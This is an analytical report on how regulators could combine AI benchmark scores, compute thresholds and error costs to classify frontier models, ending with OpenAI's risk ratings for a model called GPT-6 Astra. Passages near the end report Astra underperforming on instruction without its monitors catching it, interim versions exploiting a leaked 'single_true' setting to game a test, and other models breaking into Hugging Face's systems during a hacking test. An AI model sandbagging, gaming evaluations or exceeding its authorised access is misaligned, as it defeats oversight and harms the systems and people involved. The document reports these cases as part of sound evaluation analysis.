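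Unwelcome results do not make a formula wrong, but Ravallion's objection is also fair, because it concerns trade-offs that nobody had openly chosen. An AI regulator who switches from one mean to another would likewise change how much one score must rise to offset a fall in another, even if the published weights stayed the same.

The choice of method can matter more for a risk classification than for a ranking. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index*, which defends the new formula, reports that the rival methods rank countries in much the same order, so the choice makes little difference to a ranking. But a risk class depends on a cut-off, and two methods that agree on nearly every rank can still put models near the cut-off in different classes.

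### Recounting the JRC table

Hobbhahn and colleagues compiled a table of 33 models on which the rules can be compared directly, again with GPT-4o as the reference model. The cut-off for each rule is GPT-4o's result under that rule, which is its score on each test, its mean or its minimum. The weights are equal, and GPT-4o is included in the class.

| Rule | Models in the class | Difference from the arithmetic mean |
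|---|---|---|
| Match GPT-4o on all four tests | 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B leave |
| Match it on at least three | 7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B leave |
| Arithmetic mean | 9 | |
| Geometric mean | 10 | Mistral Large enters |
| Minimum | 11 | GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro enter |
| Match it on at least two | 11 | GPT-4o mini and Nova Pro enter |
| Match it on any one test | 16 | Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini, Nova Pro, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B enter |

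The most inclusive rule puts more than three times as many models in the class as the strictest rule, even with the same data and reference model.

Mistral Large enters under the geometric mean because its results are slightly more even than GPT-4o's. Its arithmetic mean is lower (0.635 against 0.638), but its geometric mean is higher (0.612 against 0.610). In the family of generalised means, the two models tie at a p of about 0.4. Mistral Large's classification therefore depends on whether p is set at 0.3 or 0.5, and a regulator would have trouble explaining why it should be 0.3.

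Using the minimum excludes Mistral Large, whose weakest result is 0.419, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4o. It includes GPT-4o mini, whose weakest result is 0.444, and Nova Pro, but only because Nova Pro ties with GPT-4o at 0.439. Each of the twelve models with the highest combined scores has its weakest result on GPQA-diamond, the test of hard science questions, so the minimum ranks these models by GPQA-diamond alone.

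The maximum has the same problem. Those twelve models all do best on HumanEval, the set of simple programming tasks, so taking each model's highest score would rank them by HumanEval alone. With GPT-4o's 0.902 as the cut-off, only five models would be in the class. The "any" rule would include the 16 that match GPT-4o on at least one test, because it compares each score with that test's own cut-off. A minimum or maximum makes sense only if a given score means about the same level of ability on every test, which is not true of raw percentages.

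ELECTRE Tri gives intermediate results. If λ is one half, a model must match GPT-4o on at least two of the four tests, and 11 do. A veto on shortfalls of more than 10 percentage points removes GPT-4o mini, which is 10.3 points behind on MMLU-Pro. A 5-point veto leaves seven models.

The sequential gates in the JRC proposal do not change the result here. Fourteen models pass the first gate of 65% on MMLU-Pro, and 11 of them meet both minimums in the second step. The final comparison of combined scores leaves nine, the same nine as without the gates. The result is also the same if the second step excludes only models that miss both minimums. Under the stricter reading, which requires models to meet both, the evaluator needs 72 test runs instead of 132, counting one run per model and benchmark. The saving would be larger in the full proposal, since the expensive agent tests come last.

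### Which results do not depend on the rule

Five models match or beat GPT-4o on every test: o3-mini, o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o itself. Another 17 score below it on every test. Every rule in the table must therefore include the five and exclude the 17.

This follows from two properties that any sensible rule should have. A higher score must never lower a model's result, and a model that scores lower than another on every test must get a lower result. With GPT-4o's result as the cut-off, the first property puts the five models in the class and the second keeps the 17 out. This holds for any weights, as long as none is negative. The choice of rule therefore affects only the remaining 11 models, a third of the table.

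A regulator could narrow disputes by first publishing the models that fall inside or outside the risk class under every rule, and then giving reasons for how it classified the others. Providers of models in the first list would gain nothing by disputing which mean or weights to use.

The method settles fewer cases as the number of tests grows. If results on different tests were unrelated and each model had an even chance of beating the reference on each test, one model in eight would be ahead on all or behind on all with four tests, and about one in 500 with ten. The method settles two thirds of the table with four benchmarks of general ability because models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. It would probably settle much less with tests of separate hazards.

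Agreement between rules does not protect against bad data. DeepSeek-R1 is among the 17 because of its faulty test runs, and no rule can correct for that. Small score differences can also change a classification. Llama 3.1 405B is out under every rule, but another 0.3 percentage points on MMLU-Pro would have matched GPT-4o's score and brought it in under the "any" rule.

That rule is the most exposed to errors, because one wrong score is enough to admit a model. It admits Llama 2 7B for an implausible 73% in mathematics, although the model scores 8% on MMLU-Pro and 15% on HumanEval. It also admits Llama 3 8B on a 0.1-point lead in mathematics. Neither is a convincing candidate for a class of the most advanced models. But an isolated result like the 73% is a good reason to run the test again, and a regulator who looked only at averages would probably overlook it.

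### When an average hides the danger

The case against averaging is strongest when the signals are tests of dangerous skills. Suppose a regulator tests for four hazards, such as hacking and virus design, and scores each from 0 to 1. A specialist model gets 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other three, while a generalist gets 0.3 on all four. Both models average 0.3, even though the specialist scored much higher on one hazard.

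| Rule | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of the safety scores, subtracted from 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The arithmetic mean gives the two models the same combined score, and the geometric mean gives the specialist a lower one. But the specialist is more useful to someone who wants to cause harm, because that person doesn't need a model that is equally good at hacking and virus design.

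The Human Development Index is a misleading precedent here because it measures good things. People need health, schooling and income together, so it makes sense to penalise a country for neglecting one of them. With hazards, one high score should make the total worse. A regulator who likes the HDI's logic can apply it to safety scores instead, each defined as 1 minus the hazard score. The specialist's safety scores are 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their geometric mean is 0.52, so the specialist's risk score is 1 minus 0.52, or 0.48.

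The veto in ELECTRE Tri needs the same reversal. In its usual form, it would keep a model out of the risk class because of one poor score. A regulator should instead apply it to the ordinary class, so that a model counts as ordinary only if most of its scores are below the reference and none is far above it. If a model in the JRC table counted as ordinary when at least three of its scores were below GPT-4o's and none was more than 10 points above, 12 models would be in the risk class. Eleven of them match GPT-4o on at least two tests, and the other, Llama 2 7B, is included because of its mathematics score.

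Averages still have some advantages. Skills can depend on each other, so a model that knows virology but can't follow a plan or explain a procedure may not help a novice much. An average of general and specialised tests partly captures this dependence, though a test of the whole task would capture it better. Averages also cancel out random errors, while the "any" rule accumulates them.

### False alarms and missed cases

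Suppose a regulator uses ten tests, and each wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of harmless models. If the errors are independent and one alarm is enough, the chance that a harmless model sets off at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

Four in ten harmless models would enter the class. To reduce that share to 5%, the regulator would have to cut each test's false alarm rate to 0.5%, which would make the tests miss more dangerous models.

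Requiring every test to agree causes the opposite problem. If four tests each detect 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all four detect

0.9^4 = 0.66

or about two thirds. A third of the dangerous models would escape, even though each test on its own misses only a tenth.

Both calculations assume that the tests make errors independently. If all ten tests were wrong about the same harmless models, the false alarm rate would stay at 5%, and if the four tests missed the same dangerous models, they would still detect 90% together. Real tests fall between these cases and full independence, so the false alarm rate would be between 5% and 40%, and the detection rate between 66% and 90%.

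A compromise is to treat tests of the same hazard differently from tests of different hazards. Three tests of hacking measure the same skill, so it is reasonable to average them or require a majority. Hacking and virus design are separate routes to harm, so an alarm on either should be enough.

Suppose four hazards have three tests each, and a hazard counts as present if at least two of its tests are positive. A model enters the class if any hazard is present. With the same error rates and independent errors, this rule detects 97% of the models that have a given hazard. A harmless model has about a 3% chance of entering the class, compared with 46% if one positive result among the 12 tests were enough. The 97% is optimistic, because a model that deliberately underperforms on one hacking test will probably do so on the others. Even so, requiring a majority of tests for each hazard, but only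 one hazard for the class, seems a better starting point than any single rule applied to all 12 tests.

### Laws as combination rules

Legislators have also chosen combination rules, usually without calling them that. All the laws in this table set a compute threshold, but they combine it with other conditions in different ways.

| Law | Who or what has the heavier duties | Status in early December 2026 |
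|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models with high-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) or with a Commission decision | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations and with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same two conditions as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two conditions as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

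Article 51 of the EU AI Act joins its conditions with "or", and providers can rebut the compute presumption. Other evidence can therefore offset high compute if the provider makes the case for it, but low compute can't offset strong test results. This suits compute because it is a good early warning but a poor measure of danger. Each condition added to an "or" rule produces more false alarms, and the rebuttal lets providers correct some of them.

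California's SB 53 applies its heavier duties only to developers that meet both a compute test and a revenue test. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. Everyone who trains one must publish a report when releasing it and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use.

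Revenue is hardly evidence that a model is dangerous. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 10^27 operations and still have only the act's lighter duties. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the act that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Kimi K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models but solves four fifths of its developer's hacking tasks, which suggests that such risk may come soon.

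The "and" rule has practical advantages that the act spells out. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A developer can plan its compute and already knows last year's revenue, whereas a composite of test scores can be calculated only once the model exists. Compute would be harder for outsiders to verify, because few developers publish it.

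SB 53 uses test results at a later stage. Large developers must set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, possibly in several tiers, and reduce risks according to the results. In effect, the law applies its criteria in sequence. Two easily checked conditions determine who must test for catastrophic risk, and the test results then determine what precautions follow. The law therefore doesn't require testing of a small model, even if it has a dangerous skill.

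New York's RAISE Act originally used cost as its second condition, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two conditions largely measure the same thing, and the cost condition would have weakened the law as computing became cheaper. On chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and 30% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 93 million chip-hours. A model trained with that much computing would be covered at $2 an hour, when it costs $185 million, but exempt at $1 an hour, when it costs $93 million.

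The 2026 amendment removed this problem by adopting California's definitions. The heavier duties now depend on revenue, so fewer developers have them (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the amended text on the New York State Senate's website. Large developers must register by then, and the state opened registration in November, when the attorney general also announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). Illinois will apply the same two conditions from the same day (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)).

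With a common rule, developers do one calculation instead of three, but the states also make the same mistakes. For example, a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would be outside all three laws, whatever its test scores.

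## Setting the cut-off

A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations triggers no special duties under the three state laws, which set the cut-off at 10^26, but the EU sets it at 10^25 and presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. A combined score also needs a cut-off, and moving it can change more classifications than adjusting the weights.

### Four kinds of cut-off

| Kind | Example | Main weakness |
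|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity | 10^25 FLOP of training compute | More models pass it every year |
| Reference model | At least GPT-4o's score | The data do not show which model to pick |
| Share of the frontier | The ten best models, or all within a year of the leader | Old models leave the class without becoming safer |
| Absolute level of danger | Additional expected harm above a set amount | Harm estimates are very uncertain |

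A cut-off relative to the frontier can be a number of models or a distance behind the leader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. Under a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a model must outperform all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

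For an absolute level of danger, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes to estimate the harm that people could cause by misusing a model. Analysts divide each risk into scenarios, separate the harm that would happen anyway from what AI adds, and use benchmark scores to estimate the addition. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs €5 million. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, it adds

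1,000 × 0.01 × €5 million = €50 million a year

If the provider keeps the weights closed and blocks half of the misuse, the addition falls to €25 million. With a cut-off of €40 million, the model is in the class only if the provider releases the weights. But someone still has to choose that cut-off, and according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms.

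### Moving the reference model

The JRC table of 33 models shows how much the choice of reference matters. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as the cut-off, but their first-component scores also work with any other model. The last row below uses Epoch AI's list of models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train.

| Cut-off | Models in the class |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's score (0.99) | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score (1.78) | 6 |
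| o1-preview's score (2.79) | 2 |
| No more than 1 point behind the leader (2.11) | 3 |
| More than 10^25 FLOP, by Epoch's estimates | 7 |

Changing the reference model from GPT-4o to o1-preview removes seven of the nine models from the class. Most changes to the weights have a much smaller effect. If a regulator keeps GPT-4o as the reference, takes a plain average and counts any one of the four tests twice, the class contains between eight and ten models.

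The compute line produces a different group, not just a different number. Only four of its seven models reach GPT-4o's score. The other three are Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Opus. The top scorer, o3-mini, is outside because Epoch thinks it was too small to have needed 10^25 FLOP. (The count treats o1-preview as a version of o1, for which Epoch has no numerical estimate.)

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend a cut-off that separates the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest. This assumes that the regulator already knows which models are the most advanced. A cut-off is easier to apply where the gap between scores is wide. Mistral Large is only 0.05 points behind GPT-4o, so a small test error could move it above a cut-off set between them, whereas the next model after Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 0.44 points behind. But a wide gap is not evidence that the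 models above it are dangerous.

### The costs of a wrong decision

A cut-off can also follow from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, C_false the cost of designating a harmless model and C_miss the cost of leaving out a dangerous one. Designation has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and leaving the model out has one of p × C_miss. Designation is therefore the cheaper choice when

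p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Nine in ten models right at that cut-off are harmless, but designating them is still correct given how much worse a miss is.

C_miss covers only the harm that the duties would have prevented. Suppose a false alarm costs €5 million, a dangerous model causes €1 billion of harm, and the duties would prevent a fifth of that harm. C_miss is then €200 million and the cut-off is 5/205, or 2.4%. A regulator who counted the full €1 billion would get 0.5% and designate too many models.

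The formula uses a probability, and a combined score of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of danger. Suppose records showed that 4% of models scoring 0.5 turned out to be dangerous, 10% of those scoring 0.6 and 25% of those scoring 0.7. Someone who thinks a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm should then put the cut-off at 0.6. If they thought it was three times as bad, the cut-off would be 0.7, and if 24 times, 0.5. No such records exist for AI models, so experts have to estimate p, and the resulting cut-off is less exact than the formula suggests.

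People disagree about the ratio partly because mistakes affect them differently. The provider pays for unnecessary evaluations and security, and its customers may get the model later. If the regulator misses a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on the public, and the provider suffers only through lawsuits or a damaged reputation. A provider that counts only its own losses will therefore want a higher cut-off than the public.

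Governments can have a similar bias, since compliance costs fall on developers at home while a missed model could do harm anywhere. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms. But experts without that interest, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revised threshold and a rebuttal mechanism.

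False alarms also take up the regulator's time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. That is more than two people per model if the class contains 15 models, but if it contains 165, each person has four or five. Time spent on harmless models then makes the unit more likely to overlook a dangerous one.

### Why a fixed compute line takes in more models

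The figure of 165 is a forecast from Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They projected how much compute the industry would use for training and how it would divide that compute among models of different sizes, basing the division on data from 2017 to 2023. For April 2025, they cite an Epoch estimate of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch made a similar projection for 10^26 FLOP in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

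| Forecast by | Compute line | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 FLOP | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 (median 165) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 FLOP | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 (median 81) |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 FLOP | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |
| Kumar and Manning | A tenth of the largest training run | 14 to 16 new models a year up to 2028 (medians) |

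Both forecasts use a database of notable models, so they probably miss some smaller ones. But they also count some models that EU duties would not cover, because those models are available only in other countries, such as China.

Epoch's list of models above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries and stops in mid-2025, and there seems to be no reliable public count for 2026. If the number grew steadily from 30 in April 2025 to Kumar and Manning's median forecast for 2028, there would be roughly 60 today. That is consistent with Bertuzzi's report in April that tens of models would soon exceed 10^25 FLOP, but it is only an interpolation.

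Even the 2025 count is uncertain. Epoch rates nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it could not rule out another 22 models. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch often infers compute from benchmark scores, and such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They also aren't independent evidence if a composite indicator already includes the same scores.

*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. The current threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. The paper's forecasts for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP. According to the paper, compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20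 most advanced models.

Raising the cut-off once would not keep the number of models above it that low for long. The study estimates that training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, so the compute used for frontier models increases tenfold in about a year and a half. Epoch expects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027, roughly the number above 10^25 in April 2025. The recommended cut-off is therefore already becoming too low to meet the study's target.

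Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cut-off, because they achieve the same capability with less compute. If the cut-off rises instead, it could miss models as capable as earlier members of the class. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) warns that a compute threshold may quickly become a poor proxy for risk. Erben and colleagues accept that the approach would fail if developers could greatly improve existing models with little additional compute, but they saw no sign of this in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gain in hacking skill may be such a sign, although its extra post-training may have needed a lot of compute.

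No plausible compute cut-off handles specialised models well. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should be able to designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because of its biological inputs and outputs and its state-of-the-art ability in protein design. The argument depends on ESM3 counting as a general-purpose model, which is doubtful under the Commission's usual test of generating language, images or video. If ESM3 is dangerous, raising the cut-off to 10^26 would still leave it out, and lowering the cut-off enough to include it would also capture a great many harmless models.

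### Why a relative line releases old models

Erben and colleagues also consider a cut-off that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Grok-3 has the largest run on Epoch's mid-2025 list, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so the cut-off would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Six models on the list have estimates at or above that figure, and eight more have no numerical estimate. The class would therefore have 6 to 14 members, close to the study's target, and would no longer include GPT-4.

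Such a line depends on what one company does and discloses. If a developer announced a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the line would rise to 5 × 10^26 and Grok-3 itself would no longer be in the class. The study suggests using the trend across several frontier models instead, which would make the line less sensitive to any single run.

Reference models need updating as well. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect older models to drop out as the cut-off rises with each six-monthly update. The Frontier Model Forum's definition has the same effect without a regulator having to act. In March 2025, when Claude 3 Opus had been available for a year, 13 models in the JRC table outscored it. GPT-4o reached the same age in May, and only eight models outscored it. By mid-September the reference model was o1-preview, and only o3-mini outscored it. The class shrank from 13 models to one in six months, although no score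 in the table changed.

Ending oversight of old models is sometimes reasonable. Defenders may have better AI by then, and society may have learned to deal with abilities that once seemed alarming. It also frees staff to examine new models. But these reasons depend on changes outside the model, and the passing of a year does not show that those changes have happened. The reasons are weakest for open-weight models, which attackers can keep using and modifying after oversight ends.

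Erben and colleagues ask whether the law is meant to give early notice of new capabilities or to cover every model that has reached a certain level. A cut-off that moves with the frontier suits the first purpose and the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. The second purpose needs a fixed level of danger for each hazard. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that a regulator could combine the two by setting one threshold for general capability and others for particular risks, any of which would be enough to place a model in the class. The regulator could then remove a model that has fallen behind the frontier only if it is also below every hazard threshold. The class would be larger than under a purely relative cut-off, but a model would not leave it just because a competitor had published a better one.

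### Several classes or a grey zone

All the additional EU duties apply from the same cut-off, even though some cost far more than others. Under the error-cost formula, each duty should have its own. Suppose incident reporting costs €100,000 and would prevent €2 million of harm if the model is dangerous, while stronger security costs €10 million and would prevent €40 million. Reporting is worthwhile above a probability of 0.1/2.1, or about 5%, and security above 10/50, or 20%. If the two duties share a cut-off, it is 10.1/52.1, or about 19%. Neither duty then applies to a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous, although reporting would be worthwhile.

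Several classes would fix this, and each line would matter less because crossing it would add only some of the duties. But more lines also mean more borderline cases and disputes, and 36 people could not handle many of them. Two or three levels of duty, with the least demanding duties starting early, seem better than a single line or a separate line for each duty.

A grey zone lets the regulator gather more evidence before deciding whether to designate a model. Suppose a false alarm costs €1 million, a miss €9 million and a thorough test €300,000, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. A perfect test would have a lower expected cost than leaving the model out when 9p > 0.3, and a lower expected cost than designating it immediately when 1 − p > 0.3. Testing would therefore be worthwhile when p is between 3% and 70%. If the test misses a tenth of dangerous models and wrongly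 flags 5% of harmless ones, the range shrinks to between 4% and 35%. The regulator should test models in that range first and decide on the others immediately.

The Act has no formal grey zone. The closest thing is the provider's right to rebut the compute presumption, which leaves out models just below the threshold. Testing also takes time, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers notify the regulator a few weeks before training begins, when training is complete, and when the model is final. With that notice, the regulator could arrange the tests before release.

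A grey zone would also allow for the uncertainty in compute figures. Erben and colleagues report that estimates from hardware and estimates from parameters differ by at most a factor of two. A regulator could therefore treat 5 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP as the grey zone around the present threshold of 10^25. Nine of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list are in the upper part of that zone, between 10^25 and 2 × 10^25. For these models, the regulator would learn more from a capability test than from a more exact count of operations.

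## Reaching a finding of dangerous capability from test results

To settle cases in the grey zone, a regulator has to turn test scores into a finding about a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. AI developers already do this under their own safety policies, and their findings for a single model can differ widely between dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra, released in September, as Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. Astra's score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index does not show which of the three calls for the strictest precautions.

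### From scores to levels at OpenAI

The levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical if it could introduce unprecedented new ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI must have safeguards in place for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations to management, which makes the decision.

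OpenAI does not assign its models a level for persuasion because its framework does not cover it. The EU's code of practice, by contrast, lists harmful manipulation among its four main systemic risks.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the policy includes almost no information about the tests. Readers have to look for that in the system cards that OpenAI publishes with its models. The Astra card gives an "indicative threshold" for many tests, often the score that only the best fifth of human experts reach, but it gives no rule for how many thresholds a model must pass. The level is an overall judgement that uses the thresholds as evidence.

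### What a pass or a failure shows

How strongly a test result should change the estimate that a model is dangerous depends on how difficult the test is. Suppose 10% of the models reviewed are dangerous, and the regulator can choose between an easy test and a hard one.

| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Probability of danger after a pass | Probability of danger after a failure |
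|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 60% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Hard | 50% | 1% | 85% | 5% |

Failing an easy test, such as exam questions on virology, is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, because nearly every dangerous model would pass, but passing it says little about whether the model is dangerous. Passing a hard test, such as breaking into a well-defended system, is good evidence of danger. Failing the hard test only halves the probability that the model is dangerous, since half of the dangerous models fail it too.

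As models improve, easy tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for the High level in cybersecurity because new models do too well on them.

Failing a test is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability if the model did not do its best. OpenAI describes all its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. When the company's testers instructed Astra to underperform, the company's monitors did not catch it. This makes every low score slightly less reassuring, though it does not show that Astra held back in the real tests.

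### A precautionary finding in biology

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI thinks a lack of practical laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for novices, so its four tests cover diagnosing why an experiment went wrong and know-how that experts rarely write down.

Astra refused to answer some of the questions. To avoid underestimating it, OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

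| Test | Threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, partly with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four tests on the plain scores and three on the adjusted ones. The difference comes from the tacit knowledge test, which has 60 questions. Astra answered about 38 correctly and refused about 16. It needed 10 of those 16 to reach 80%, and it was right on 86% of the questions it did answer. So the pass on the adjusted score is plausible, though the refused questions may have been harder than the rest.

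Counting refusals as correct is less suitable for comparing models, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training, which made the model refuse more often. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra before release, instead leaves refused questions out of the calculation, which is better for following trends. OpenAI's adjustment is still safer for ruling out danger.

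The thresholds are also uncertain. The 31% comes from a panel of 36 virologists, but the 36.4% comes from a panel of only 12 scientists, so a couple of unusually good or bad participants could have moved the second figure noticeably.

OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High as a precaution, but said that further studies of whether the model helps people in an actual laboratory might change that decision. It is also considering retiring its tests of tacit knowledge and unpublished protocols, because models may be close to the highest scores these tests can usefully measure. Without them, Astra would have one pass and one failure, so a rule based on counting passes would be fragile here. It seems fairer to read the finding as a failure to rule out danger.

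Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it applied the third tier of safeguards in its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model had the dangerous capability, but it could no longer clearly rule that out, as it had for earlier models. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous level, which creates a formal stage, much like a grey zone, for models whose dangerous capability cannot be ruled out. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the level itself, and the company prepared safeguards in advance.

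### Ruling out the Critical level in biology

The Critical level in biology covers models that can help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering process without people. OpenAI used four tests in which models predict the results of mostly unpublished laboratory experiments. The table gives the best score from either the released Astra or a version trained not to refuse.

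| Prediction task | Threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of modified viral shells | at least 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | at least 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Entry of viruses into cells | at least 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | at most 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, so OpenAI decided that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The four results are consistent, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because the tests are hard and a dangerous model might also fail them. The tests also cover only the design of new biological agents, although OpenAI's own list of obstacles includes creative ideas, laboratory work and operational help. The thresholds are also preliminary. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts for three of the tests, and it says that setting a threshold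 was difficult.

A score can also mislead when the test software reveals something the model isn't supposed to know. In one test, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of Astra worked this out from the name of a setting in the test software, which contained the words "single_true". The final version scored 0%, compared with 7.6% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI dropped the test partly because of this leak.

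SecureBio's results in the system card are also mixed. Astra set records on two versions of a virology test, roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9% against 66.5%), and did worse on another (61.6% against 67.6%). Astra was also among the first models in SecureBio's tests to design usable proteins within the time and computing limits. This matters more for the Critical level than a few points on the other tests, whose average would suggest little change.

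### The Critical rating in cybersecurity

Under the framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened (well-protected) real-world systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra met either condition. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level from early results. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing. There was some urgency because other OpenAI models had earlier broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a hacking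 test.

Just over three weeks later, OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, and the system card describe the evidence:

| Evidence | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| 41 known flaws in a browser component | Full score | Astra may have seen some of them in training |
| 20 flaws in the same component, disclosed after Astra's training data ends | Far more successful attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol; two unknown flaws found along the way | A single piece of software |
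| Unaided attack on a hardened browser | Success after 29 hours, and on the official release after 12 more | The first version lacked some protections |
| Unaided attack on a hardened operating system | Full control within 12 hours | Astra started with an ordinary user's access |
| 226 challenges set by the security firm Irregular | 86 solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No success against fully hardened targets |

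The full score in the first row is probably the least informative result. In one task, Astra could not exploit the flaw it had been given, so it used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI built the newer set of flaws to deal with this problem.

Of the test results, Irregular's are the hardest to reconcile with the finding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 63% on Easy challenges and 39% on Hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges. (GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty for a model.) Since both conditions for the Critical level mention hardened targets, someone who had only Irregular's results might well have rated GPT-6 Astra High rather than Critical.

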